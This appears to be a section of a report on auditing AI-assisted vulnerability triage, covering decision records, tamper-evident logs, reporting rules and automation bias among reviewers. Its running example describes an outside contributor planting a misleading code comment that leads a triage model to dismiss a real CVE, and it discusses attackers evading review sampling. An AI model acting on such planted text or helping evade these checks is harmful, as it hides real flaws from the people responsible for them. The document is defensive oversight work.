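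The program that closes findings also depends on its evidence being genuine. A contributor who can alter the analyser, its settings or the list of released components could make a false dismissal pass every check. The team should use copies of all three that contributors can't change, and developers shouldn't approve the dismissal of findings in their own code.

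## What must be recorded so that a triage decision can be checked later?

To check a dismissal, an auditor needs the inputs the triage system read, the model's answer and the rule that allowed someone to close the finding. The auditor can't test a decision recorded only as "false positive" with a date. A fuller record can show that a comment or score changed the verdict, but not whether that comment or score was accurate. EU and US rules mostly set deadlines for reporting and fixing vulnerabilities, and largely let organisations decide what to record about triage decisions.

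### One dismissed finding

Suppose a company sells invoicing software that includes a compression library. A scanner reports that the library has a CVE that lets an attacker run code by sending a specially made archive. A model reads the company's code and recommends dismissing the finding because the program only opens archives from the company's own build server. A security engineer approves the recommendation, and software closes the finding. The company then saves a record of the inputs, versions, reasons and approvals behind the decision.

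| Field | Entry | What an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | No. 4182: high-severity CVE in the compression library, version 2.3.1; scanner version 8.2 | Whether the same scanner still reports it |
| Code version | The exact revision of the source code and a fingerprint of the released program | Whether the dismissal has spread to code it doesn't cover |
| Inputs and origins | The upload file, with a comment on line 88 that an outside contributor added on 1 December; the call path from a static analyser | Which inputs an outsider could have written |
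| Scores on 3 December 2026 | CVSS 8.1; EPSS 0.9% (version 5); not in KEV | Whether these match the scores published that day |
| Model and prompt | Dated model version, settings, prompt version 22 and the full text sent | Which other decisions used the same model and prompt |
| Verdict | The model's complete answer, which software read as "dismiss, 94% confidence" | Whether the software read the answer correctly |
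| Evidence | Line 88: archives come only from the build server | Whether line 88 supports the claim |
| Policy | Version 14: one person may dismiss a high-severity finding if its EPSS is below 1% | Whether the policy allowed this dismissal |
| Approver | Name, role, time and a copy of what they saw | Whether they had permission, and whether they wrote the code |
| Reopen if | The code or library changes, EPSS reaches 1%, CISA adds the CVE to KEV, or 3 March 2027 arrives | Whether a condition came true and nobody reopened the finding |

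An auditor can find the mistake from the evidence field. Line 88 is a comment, so it can't restrict where archives come from. If the record contained only a summary, such as "input comes from a trusted source", the auditor would have to guess which line it was based on. The contributor might also have deleted the comment before the audit, so the record should include the text of the cited line.

The record must include the model's complete answer because software can misread it. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined 12 open-source tools that use language models to search code for vulnerabilities. Three of them expected the answer in an exact format and treated anything else, including an answer that was cut off, as "no vulnerability". An auditor who had only the final verdict would blame the model for the tool's mistake.

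The policy's full text matters for a similar reason. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studied changes to rules written in Sigma, a format for searching logs for signs of attack. It first tried to find loosened rules by looking at each rule's structure, but this mostly picked up routine maintenance. Of 8,234 revisions that changed a rule's conditions, 72% involved a negated condition or an updated value, which such methods handle poorly. For example, adding an exception to an existing list makes a rule ignore more events without changing its structure. Changing "below 1%" to "below 10%" in the company's policy would be just as easy to miss in a log that only noted "policy updated".

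### Why a dismissal needs conditions for reopening

Developers often leave suppressions in place long after the reason for them has gone. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7,357 suppression comments in 46 open-source Python projects, and their number tended to grow over time. Developers typically removed a suppression within a few months or left it for a long time. The earlier figure for suppressions that no longer hide any warning also comes from this study.

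The researchers also traced the history of suppressions in ten of the projects. In 59 of 1,537 histories, a suppression hid new warnings that appeared after a developer had added it, at least 184 in total. Six of those suppressions had been hiding nothing when the new warnings appeared.

That is only about 4% of the histories, and many of the suppressed warnings were about things like naming conventions, so the figure isn't a rate for security flaws. The count also leaves out suppressions in settings files. *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of Java projects, found that settings files usually suppress larger groups of warnings than comments do. A decision record should therefore cover changes to settings files too.

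Some of the checking can be automatic. Joelsson (2025), *Add lint warnings for unnecessary warning suppression*, is a message about a proposed change to the Java compiler. It quotes Archie Cobbs's description of a new warning for suppressions that don't suppress anything. The warning would help remove leftover suppressions before they hide a new flaw. It wouldn't catch finding 4182, where the suppression still hides the warning and the reason given for it is false.

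### Findings that disappear without a decision

A system records a decision only when it makes one, and some findings are lost before then. Evron shows that six of the 12 tools dropped one file before their model received its code, and five of those six gave no notice. In Vercel's tool deepsec, a finding could also disappear because of an old decision. If a team had marked a bug as fixed or as a false positive and the bug came back, deepsec merged the new finding into the old record and kept the old status, which left the finding out of the count, the report and the exported data.

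A tool may also reuse an old result. Evron describes a cache that kept returning "clean" verdicts for unchanged code after the tool's logic had changed. A decision record should therefore show whether the verdict is new or reused, and link a reused verdict to the original.

A team can detect missing findings by checking after each scan that every finding has a recorded status. Suppose a scanner reports 350 findings, and the records show 120 open, 190 dismissed and 30 merged as duplicates. Ten are missing, and someone needs to find out why. This count can't reveal a vulnerability in a file the scanner never read, so the team also needs a list of skipped files.

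Evron's standard for disclosure is useful here. A tool has disclosed a loss only if its report, or another output that its documentation names, identifies the dropped item or gives a count of skipped items that a reader can tie to it. A smaller total or a message in an internal log isn't enough. Evron makes no claim about how common such losses are, and most of the examples come from reading source code rather than running the tools.

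### Comparing two records

Suppose the triage system had already assessed finding 4182 two weeks earlier and kept it open. Every field matches the later record except these.

| Field | 19 November | 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on line 88 | None | Says archives come only from the build server |
| EPSS | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Model's recommendation | Keep open | Dismiss |
| Result | Open | Dismissed |

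Two inputs changed, so the comparison alone doesn't show which one affected the decision. But because the records include the full text sent to the model, the auditor can rerun the decision with one change at a time. In this example, the policy uses the EPSS score, which is not sent to the model.

| | EPSS 1.3% | EPSS 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the comment | Open | Open |
| With the comment | Open: the model recommends dismissal, but the policy forbids it | Dismissed |

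The dismissal needed both changes. The comment altered the model's recommendation, and the lower score allowed the engineer to act on it.

This doesn't prove an attack, because the contributor may have believed the comment, and EPSS scores often move for ordinary reasons. The auditor would next check what else the contributor had changed and whether many other CVEs' scores fell on the same day. To do that, they would need a record of the comment's author and the date of the score.

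### Repeating a decision

One repeat of each version isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The code-review tools described earlier sometimes rejected changes they had previously accepted, but no verdict changed in Canale's repeat run. An auditor therefore has to measure the variation in the system they are checking.

Suppose the model recommends dismissing finding 4182 in 30% of runs, whether or not the comment is present. One run with the comment and one without would still disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Suppose instead that the auditor runs each version ten times, and the model recommends dismissal nine times with the comment and twice without it. If the comment had no effect, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time.

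An exact repeat may also be impossible, because a provider can retire a model or change the software that runs it. The auditor would then be testing a different system from the one that made the decision. The saved answer is the only direct evidence of what the original model did. A company that runs its own model can keep a copy, which makes later tests more informative.

The model's explanation isn't enough to establish what caused the verdict either. A model generates its explanation from the same text as its verdict, and the explanation may leave out what determined the verdict. In the study by Shahriar and colleagues, the reminder about false alarms changed some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts even though it made no claim about the code. If the model had explained its verdict by citing a harmless-looking line, an auditor who read only the explanation would have missed the reminder's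 effect.

The model's explanation is still worth saving because an auditor can check its claims against the code. If a claim is false, the stated case for dismissal fails. Even if the claims are true, the model might have reached its verdict for another reason, which the auditor can test by removing the suspicious input and running the model again.

### When another model reads the records

A company with thousands of dismissals may want to use a language model to check the records for mistakes. But the saved inputs include any misleading text an attacker wrote, so the auditing model could make the same mistake as the triage model.

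The auditing model's copy of finding 4182 should leave out the attacker's comment and any text that repeats its false claim about the build server, even text produced by employees or trusted software. The first model's explanation and the evidence field both repeat the claim, and the engineer may have repeated it in the approval note.

As in the defences described earlier, the auditing model could judge the code before reading any comments, verdicts or explanations, and it shouldn't have permission to close findings or change records. The log must keep the original text unaltered, since the auditor needs it to work out what happened.

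### Making changes to the log detectable

An insider who got a real finding dismissed might later edit the record to hide how they did it. Append-only storage makes this harder by letting accounts add records but not change or delete them. An administrator may be able to turn that restriction off, so a company can also use a hash chain to reveal changes.

A hash function converts data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make different data with the same fingerprint. The chain works as follows:

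1. Software calculates the fingerprint of the first record.
2. It joins that fingerprint to the second record and calculates a new fingerprint of the two together.
3. It does the same for every later record. If *r*ₙ is record *n* and *H* is the hash function, the new fingerprint is *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ joined to *r*ₙ).
4. Once a day, it sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party that the company's administrators don't control.

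Each fingerprint depends on all the earlier records, so editing one record changes every fingerprint from that point on. The shortened fingerprints below are invented.

| Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone edits record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5e1a | 5e1a |
| 2 | b07c | 93f4 |
| 3 | 2d88 | c61e |

The fourth step is essential because an administrator who edits record 2 can recalculate everything after it and produce a new chain with no internal errors. The outside copy reveals the edit, since the outside party still holds 2d88 and the new chain ends in c61e. Records added since the last outside copy don't have this protection, so with daily copies an insider has up to a day to rewrite or delete them.

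The company can keep long inputs, such as source files, in separate storage and put only their fingerprints in the chain. If someone later has to delete a file because it contains a password, the auditor can still verify the chain but can no longer see what the model read.

The chain can't show that the software recorded every decision, that its clock was right, or that the inputs were true. For finding 4182, it would preserve a false comment, a verdict that relied on it and the engineer's approval. An auditor could trust that nobody had altered the record even though the decision was wrong.

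### Three existing formats

Standard formats already cover parts of such a record. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes the agency's version of SSVC, which turns five answers into one of four recommended actions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. The answers cover whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, how important the system is to the organisation's mission, and how an attack would affect the public. CISA's calculator can export these answers as a data file.

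CERT/CC, the US coordination centre that maintains SSVC, defines a record with the evaluator's role, the time and the chosen answers in *Decision Point Value Selection*. SSVC's decision table lists the result for every combination of answers, so an auditor can get the result from the recorded answers exactly, without a model. CERT/CC used to call the table a "decision tree" and changed the name partly to avoid confusion with the decision trees used in machine learning (*Use "Decision Table" Instead of "Decision Tree"*).

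An answer of "no known exploitation" doesn't show who established that or how. If misleading text led a model to choose the wrong answer, the SSVC table will give the wrong result even when it is applied correctly. SSVC is also better suited to deprioritising vulnerabilities than to dismissing them. According to CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, "Defer" means not acting at present, and many organisations will want to resolve deferred vulnerabilities eventually, perhaps within 90 days.

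VEX statements, the supplier statements described earlier, record the result of an investigation for customers. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) requires a "not affected" statement to include an impact statement that explains the details. A sample in AI_forSE's *VEX policy* also contains an author, a time, a fingerprint of the exact product and a standard code meaning that the vulnerable code never runs. These fields show a customer which build the claim covers, but they don't include the model, the prompt or the text the model relied on. Most suppliers can also choose whether to publish a VEX statement, which CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) calls a business decision.

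SARIF is the common format for static analysis results, and its current specification is OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Errata 01* (2023). A result can include a suppression entry, which records whether the suppression is in the source code or elsewhere, whether a reviewer has accepted it, rejected it or not yet decided, and optionally a reason. Microsoft (2025) changed its C++ analyser's SARIF output in July 2025 to make suppressions easier to track and justify.

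SARIF results can include fingerprints that help software recognise the same finding in a later scan. CodeQL bases its main fingerprint on the code around the finding, according to GitHub's *About SARIF output*. If a change in another file made the flaw exploitable, the fingerprint would stay the same, and an old dismissal could carry over after it is no longer correct.

| Format | Useful for checking | Needed from elsewhere |
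|---|---|---|
| SSVC | Whether the answers lead to the recorded priority | Evidence for each answer |
| VEX | Which product the claim covers, and the supplier's reason | Model, prompt, scores and internal approval |
| SARIF suppression | Where the suppression is, its review status and any reason given | Scores, policy and conditions for reopening |

For finding 4182, the company could record the scanner's result and its suppression in SARIF and publish a VEX statement for customers. It would still need its own record to link these to the comment, the EPSS score and the engineer's approval.

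### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, including software. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The manufacturer must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. These duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

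The duty to report depends on exploitation, so the company doesn't have to report finding 4182 just because a scanner found it. If a customer later reports an attack through the compression library, it will matter when the company became aware of the exploitation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says in *CRA reporting obligations* that a customer complaint or media report can start the reporting period, and advises manufacturers to decide what counts as awareness and who makes that assessment.

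Automated triage makes it harder to tell when a manufacturer became "aware" of a vulnerability, because a model might close a customer's report before anyone reads it. Article 14 doesn't specify whether the manufacturer is "aware" in that case. A decision record would at least show when the report arrived and what the system did with it.

Article 13 sets more general documentation duties, which come later. According to SAFECode, an industry group, the full requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must systematically document relevant cybersecurity aspects of their products, including vulnerabilities they become aware of, in proportion to the risks. They must also keep each product's technical documentation for at least ten years after putting the product on the market, or for the support period if that is longer. Neither article lists the fields of a triage record or requires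 manufacturers to keep a record of every dismissal for ten years.

The EU AI Act's logging duties probably don't apply to AI vulnerability triage tools. The Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't list vulnerability triage as a high-risk use. The closest category is safety components in critical infrastructure, and under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. A product that also controlled a power grid or another listed system would need a separate assessment.

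### What US federal rules require

CISA's *BOD 26-04*, issued in June 2026, requires most US federal civilian agencies to set patching deadlines according to risk. The deadline depends on whether the vulnerable system is publicly exposed, whether the CVE is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives them partial or total control. The directive replaces the 2021 directive that created the catalogue. It doesn't cover national security systems, and private companies don't have to follow it.

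Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines. If all four factors point to high risk, agencies have three days to fix the vulnerability and must also check whether someone has already exploited it on that system. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the three-day limit "extremely aggressive".

CISA publishes three of the four answers for every CVE, so an auditor can compare an agency's saved copy with the public data. The agency has to determine the fourth, exposure, itself. If an employee or a model wrongly records a public server as internal, the agency may apply a longer deadline, so the evidence for that answer is especially worth keeping. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) also advises agencies to automate their reports to CISA on fixing KEV vulnerabilities.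 Those reports track whether an agency has fixed a vulnerability, but not why it dismissed one.

A separate White House memo from May 2026 covers security logs, such as records of user identity and changes to access rights. According to PubKGroup, agencies must keep these logs searchable for six months and retrievable for 12 months. These logs could help an auditor identify who closed a finding, but a wrong dismissal may go unnoticed for more than a year. To investigate such a mistake later, an agency would have to keep the decision record for as long as it uses the affected software.

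## How can people review dismissals without merely approving them?

Reviewers catch more of a model's mistakes if they judge each case before seeing the model's verdict. In a Microsoft experiment, security analysts missed 46% of malicious emails when an AI agent had wrongly labelled them harmless, and 17% when they saw no label. But people can review only a small share of dismissals, and a random sample will probably miss a single dismissal caused by an attacker. A team also needs to select the dismissals that an attacker is most likely to have influenced.

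### Two kinds of mistake

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated judgement without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a model's recommendation to dismiss a real SQL injection. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, for example by checking the finding on line 40 and overlooking an unreported flaw on line 60.

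Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both. They gave 120 medical students nine invented cases and simulated prescribing software. Each case included one dangerous prescription. The software gave no alerts, correct alerts, or wrong alerts that missed the dangerous prescription and warned about a safe medicine.

| Alerts | Dangerous prescriptions missed | Safe medicines withheld |
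|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong, and the software included a drug reference they could check. The false warning may also have distracted them from the dangerous prescription, so the lack of an alert about that prescription might not explain the whole rise in missed errors.

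Experience reduces reviewers' tendency to accept wrong AI suggestions but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The system gave ten correct suggestions to establish its credibility, then gave wrong ones in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

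Training has a limited effect too. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Deliberate errors in ChatGPT's suggestions still significantly lowered their diagnostic scores. In an aviation study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

### Security analysts and code reviewers

Most of the evidence comes from medicine and aviation. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* notes that studies of trust grounded in security operations are still limited. Some of these studies address a different question. For example, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The study shows what the analysts used the model for, but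 the survey does not report how often they noticed its mistakes.

In the most relevant experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent and could read its reasons, while a control group saw neither. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue: a malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared, with a plausible reason attached, and a harmless email that it appeared to have flagged.

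| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' error | With verdict | Without verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, labelled harmless | Missed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | Flagged it | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, labelled malicious | Flagged it | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, labelled malicious | Missed it | 12% | 18% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Analysts tended to accept the agent's reassurances but didn't simply accept its warnings. Liu and Gao found a similar asymmetry in language models.

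Seeing a "harmless" verdict seems mainly to have made analysts less willing to flag any email. They flagged 29 percentage points fewer of the malicious emails and 21 points fewer of the harmless ones. The verdict therefore prevented many false alarms, and a team that hides it will probably have more of them.

The order of the emails may have contributed. Analysts who saw verdicts got the five flagged emails first, so every later email carried a "harmless" label, while the control group's emails were in random order. A third group had the sorted queue without verdicts, which could have separated the two effects, but Bono doesn't report how many planted emails that group missed.

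Bono, who works at Microsoft, concludes that analysts shouldn't review emails the agent has cleared, because they would mostly agree with it. But analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of the planted emails, and with no review they would have caught none. The control group, which didn't see the verdict, caught 83%, so it may be better to keep the review and hide the verdict. Bono's stronger argument is that skipping the cleared emails saves time. Analysts who did so would have found 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, depending on the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails.

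Code reviewers can also let a model direct their attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted quality problems in short programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Some developers started from a GPT-4 review, which had found 42% of the planted problems on average. They reported a median of 50% of the problems, the same as developers who worked without it. They kept 89% of GPT-4's comments and mostly looked at the lines it had mentioned, so they found few of the problems it had missed.

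None of these studies tested how people check a model's dismissal of a vulnerability in code. The effect could be larger there, because a reviewer may have to follow data through several files. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check.

### When explanations help

Reviewers who see the model's reasons can check them, but the reasons can also make its verdict more persuasive. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people decided whether to accept real changes to Python code. They agreed with the AI's recommendation 67% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, 89% when it came with review comments, and 77% when the software also attached explanations to particular lines.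 Only the difference between 67% and 89% was statistically significant.

The AI's recommendation was always right in this study, so participants who agreed with it more often made better decisions. The result shows that giving reasons makes people more likely to agree with the AI, but not that it makes them accept the AI's mistakes. Participants' comments suggest that detail might help by letting people question the AI's reasoning, since everyone who did so had seen the line-by-line explanations.

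*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) included wrong advice. Participants first chose an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could switch. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who read a text explanation switched to it 73.3% of the time if they had no AI experience and 36.9% of the time if they did.

Explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. People also defer more to output that is hard to check, so a model that recommends dismissal should give reasons a reviewer can check quickly. "Line 40 converts the ID to an integer" takes a minute to confirm, while "the input comes from a trusted source" sounds just as convincing but could take an afternoon.

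### Comparing review designs

The simplest change is to hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. Bono's control group gives the best available estimate of the benefit, and Tufano and colleagues recommend a similar order for code review but didn't test it. Judging first isn't enough if the reviewer can then switch to the model's answer, as many participants did in the explanation study. The software should save the reviewer's first judgement, and if it conflicts with the model's, the finding should stay open until a second person has looked at it.

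A reviewer who starts with only the code may need a long time. A team could also provide the scanner's report and the path through the code, but withhold the model's verdict, confidence and explanation. Even then, the selection of evidence can imply a conclusion. If the model picks the lines of code, it will probably pick those that support dismissal, and the reviewer may look no further, so it is safer to have the scanner or a fixed rule choose them. For finding 4182, the reviewer would see every route by which an archive reaches the compression library, but not the contributor's comment on line 88. Gao and colleagues never showed reasons without a recommendation, so we can't tell from their study how well this works.

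Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. If two people each miss 46% of wrong dismissals and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 21%. But people who read the same misleading explanation are likely to make the same mistake. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Those crews worked together, and separate reviews might do better, so the second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's answer. Because a second review doubles the work, it makes most sense for critical findings.

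Staff may not like any of these arrangements. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) reports a survey of 720 analysts, who preferred tasks to be done either entirely by people or entirely by automation.

### Planting known vulnerabilities

A team can measure how well its reviewers do by planting real vulnerabilities among the dismissals they check. Flaws the company has already fixed are good candidates. Someone outside the review team takes the code from before the fix, adds a convincing argument for dismissal, and mixes the result into the review queue. Ideally, the argument is one the triage model produced when it wrongly dismissed the finding. Some planted items should also contain misleading comments, since reviewers who catch ordinary mistakes might still miss an attack.

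If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted cases, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. If they catch 40 of 50, the interval narrows to between 66% and 90%. A small team may need several months of planted cases to tell whether a change in its review process helped.

Reviewers can also use the catch rate to correct their estimate of real mistakes. If they find three wrong dismissals in a random sample of 300, that suggests about 100 among 10,000 dismissals. But if they catch only 80% of planted cases, they have probably missed some real ones too, and the estimate rises to 125.

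Planted cases can mislead in two ways. Reviewers might recognise an old vulnerability or find its fix in the project's history, which would make them look better than they are. They might also become more suspicious if they see too many real flaws. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold when a reading list contains more cancers than usual. In Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, 12 of the 90 AI results were deliberately wrong. That share is reasonable for an experiment, but it should be much smaller in a working queue.

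The team must keep the planted code out of released products and the false dismissals out of the triage system's training data. Software can remove those cases afterwards if the team keeps a list of them where reviewers can't read it.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose a system dismissed 10,000 findings last month, and reviewers check 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. If a share *p* of all the dismissals is wrong, the chance that the sample contains no mistakes is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for *p* = 1%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, so up to about 100 of the 10,000 dismissals could still be wrong. In general, when a sample of *n* contains no errors, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.

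This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong dismissal they see. If they catch only 54%, as Bono's analysts did when they saw the verdict, the bound rises to about 1.9%, or 185 wrong dismissals. If they catch 83%, it is 1.2%, or 120.

A random sample is far worse at finding one particular dismissal, so it can give an excellent result even when an attack has succeeded. If an attacker caused one of the 10,000 dismissals, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. If reviewers catch 54% of the wrong dismissals they see, the chance of discovering it is 1.6%. The team would have to review 5,000 dismissals to have even a 50% chance of including it.

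### Choosing dismissals to check

Random sampling gives every dismissal the same chance of review, but attackers choose their targets and often leave traces. Suppose a team can identify 400 dismissals that have a 50% chance of including the one an attacker caused. Reviewing all 400 would make the team about 17 times as likely to see that dismissal as reviewing 300 at random.

| Check dismissals where | An attack this could miss |
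|---|---|
| The original severity was high or critical | A dangerous flaw that the scanner rated low |
| Outsiders can reach the software over the internet | A flaw that the attacker plans to use after breaking in |
| A public score suddenly changed, especially if it fell below a cut-off | A score that the attacker kept from rising |
| The verdict changes when software removes text from untrusted sources | Misleading function names, or a flaw in familiar-looking code |
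| Another tool or model disagrees | A flaw that both overlook |

Software can find most of these without using reviewers' time. For example, it can rerun all 10,000 dismissals with and without the untrusted text, as an auditor would for a single finding, and send reviewers only those where the verdict clearly changed. A reviewer would then see finding 4182 even if its severity were low.

The team still needs the random sample. An attacker who learns the selection rules can try to stay outside them, while a random draw gives every dismissal some chance of review. The team should draw the sample after the decisions are final, so that an insider can't know in advance which dismissals will be reviewed. The team can estimate the overall error rate only from the random sample, because the targeted dismissals were chosen for being unusual. If 20 of the 400 targeted dismissals are wrong, that doesn't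 mean 5% of all dismissals are.

### After a reviewer finds a mistake

If a reviewer discovers that the comment on line 88 is false and that customers can upload archives, the team reopens finding 4182 at its original severity and checks whether anyone exploited the flaw while the finding was closed. The company also withdraws any statement telling customers that its product is "not affected".

The team next looks for similar findings. The false claim about the build server may also have been used to dismiss other flaws in the compression library, and the team should reopen all of those findings immediately. The same influence may also have led to dismissals that don't repeat the claim, so the team checks the contributor's other comments and code changes, and other dismissals that became possible when an EPSS score fell. If the claim turns out to be an honest mistake, the team can limit this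 part of the search.

When reviewers find a wrong dismissal, they can rerun the model without the suspicious kind of text on everything the same model and prompt dismissed. They can then reopen the findings whose verdict changes, starting with the most severe. This is better than reopening every dismissal, which would bring back the entire backlog of, say, 10,000 findings. An attacker could also exploit a full reopening by letting the team discover one wrong dismissal, so that the reopened findings displace a more valuable one.

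If the triage system learns from past decisions, the team also has to correct what the system learned. In the earlier example, one wrong dismissal led to 12 more, which would continue to support the bad rule even if the team relabelled the original finding. The team should remove every decision that relied on the mistake, then retrain the model or rebuild its memory from the corrected data. The team can then test the system on finding 4182 and on reworded versions of it, to check that the system hasn't merely memorised one case.

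A mistake found in the random sample also has to stay in the statistics after the team fixes it. One error in 300 sampled dismissals suggests about 33 in 10,000, with a 95% upper bound of about 160.

### Does review recreate the backlog?

One objection is that organisations adopted automated triage because they had no time for reviews. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a survey in which two-thirds of security operations teams couldn't keep up with their alerts, and says that many organisations never investigate nearly half of their alerts. Reviewing all 10,000 dismissals at ten minutes each, the time Tencent's developers needed, would take 1,667 hours a month, or the work of about ten full-time people.

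Reviewing a selection takes much less time. The estimate below also uses ten minutes per review. It assumes that reviewers who can't see the verdict disagree with 35% of correct dismissals, as Bono's control group did, and that a second person reviews each disagreement.

| Work per month | Findings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 300 | 50 |
| Targeted sample | 400 | 67 |
| Planted cases | 20 | 3 |
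| Second look at disagreements | 245 | 41 |
| Total | 965 | 161 |

That is about one full-time person, or a tenth of the time the model saved by making 10,000 reviews unnecessary. The estimate is sensitive to the time per review. Developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues took an average of 42 minutes to review a whole program by hand. If reviewing each finding took that long, the total would be about 675 hours. The 35% is also uncertain because it comes from emails rather than code.

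The objection is strongest against the random sample, which is an inefficient way to find vulnerabilities. If 1% of dismissals are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about three real flaws, and reviewers would probably find more by spending the same hours on the open queue. The random sample is worth reviewing mainly because it lets the team judge whether the model's error rate is acceptable.

A team that can't spare a full-time person could check 100 random dismissals a month instead of 300, which would reduce the monthly total to about 116 hours. Three months without an error would give the same upper bound of about 1% for the quarter. However, a new model or prompt could perform badly for weeks before the team noticed, so the team should return to the larger sample after changing either.
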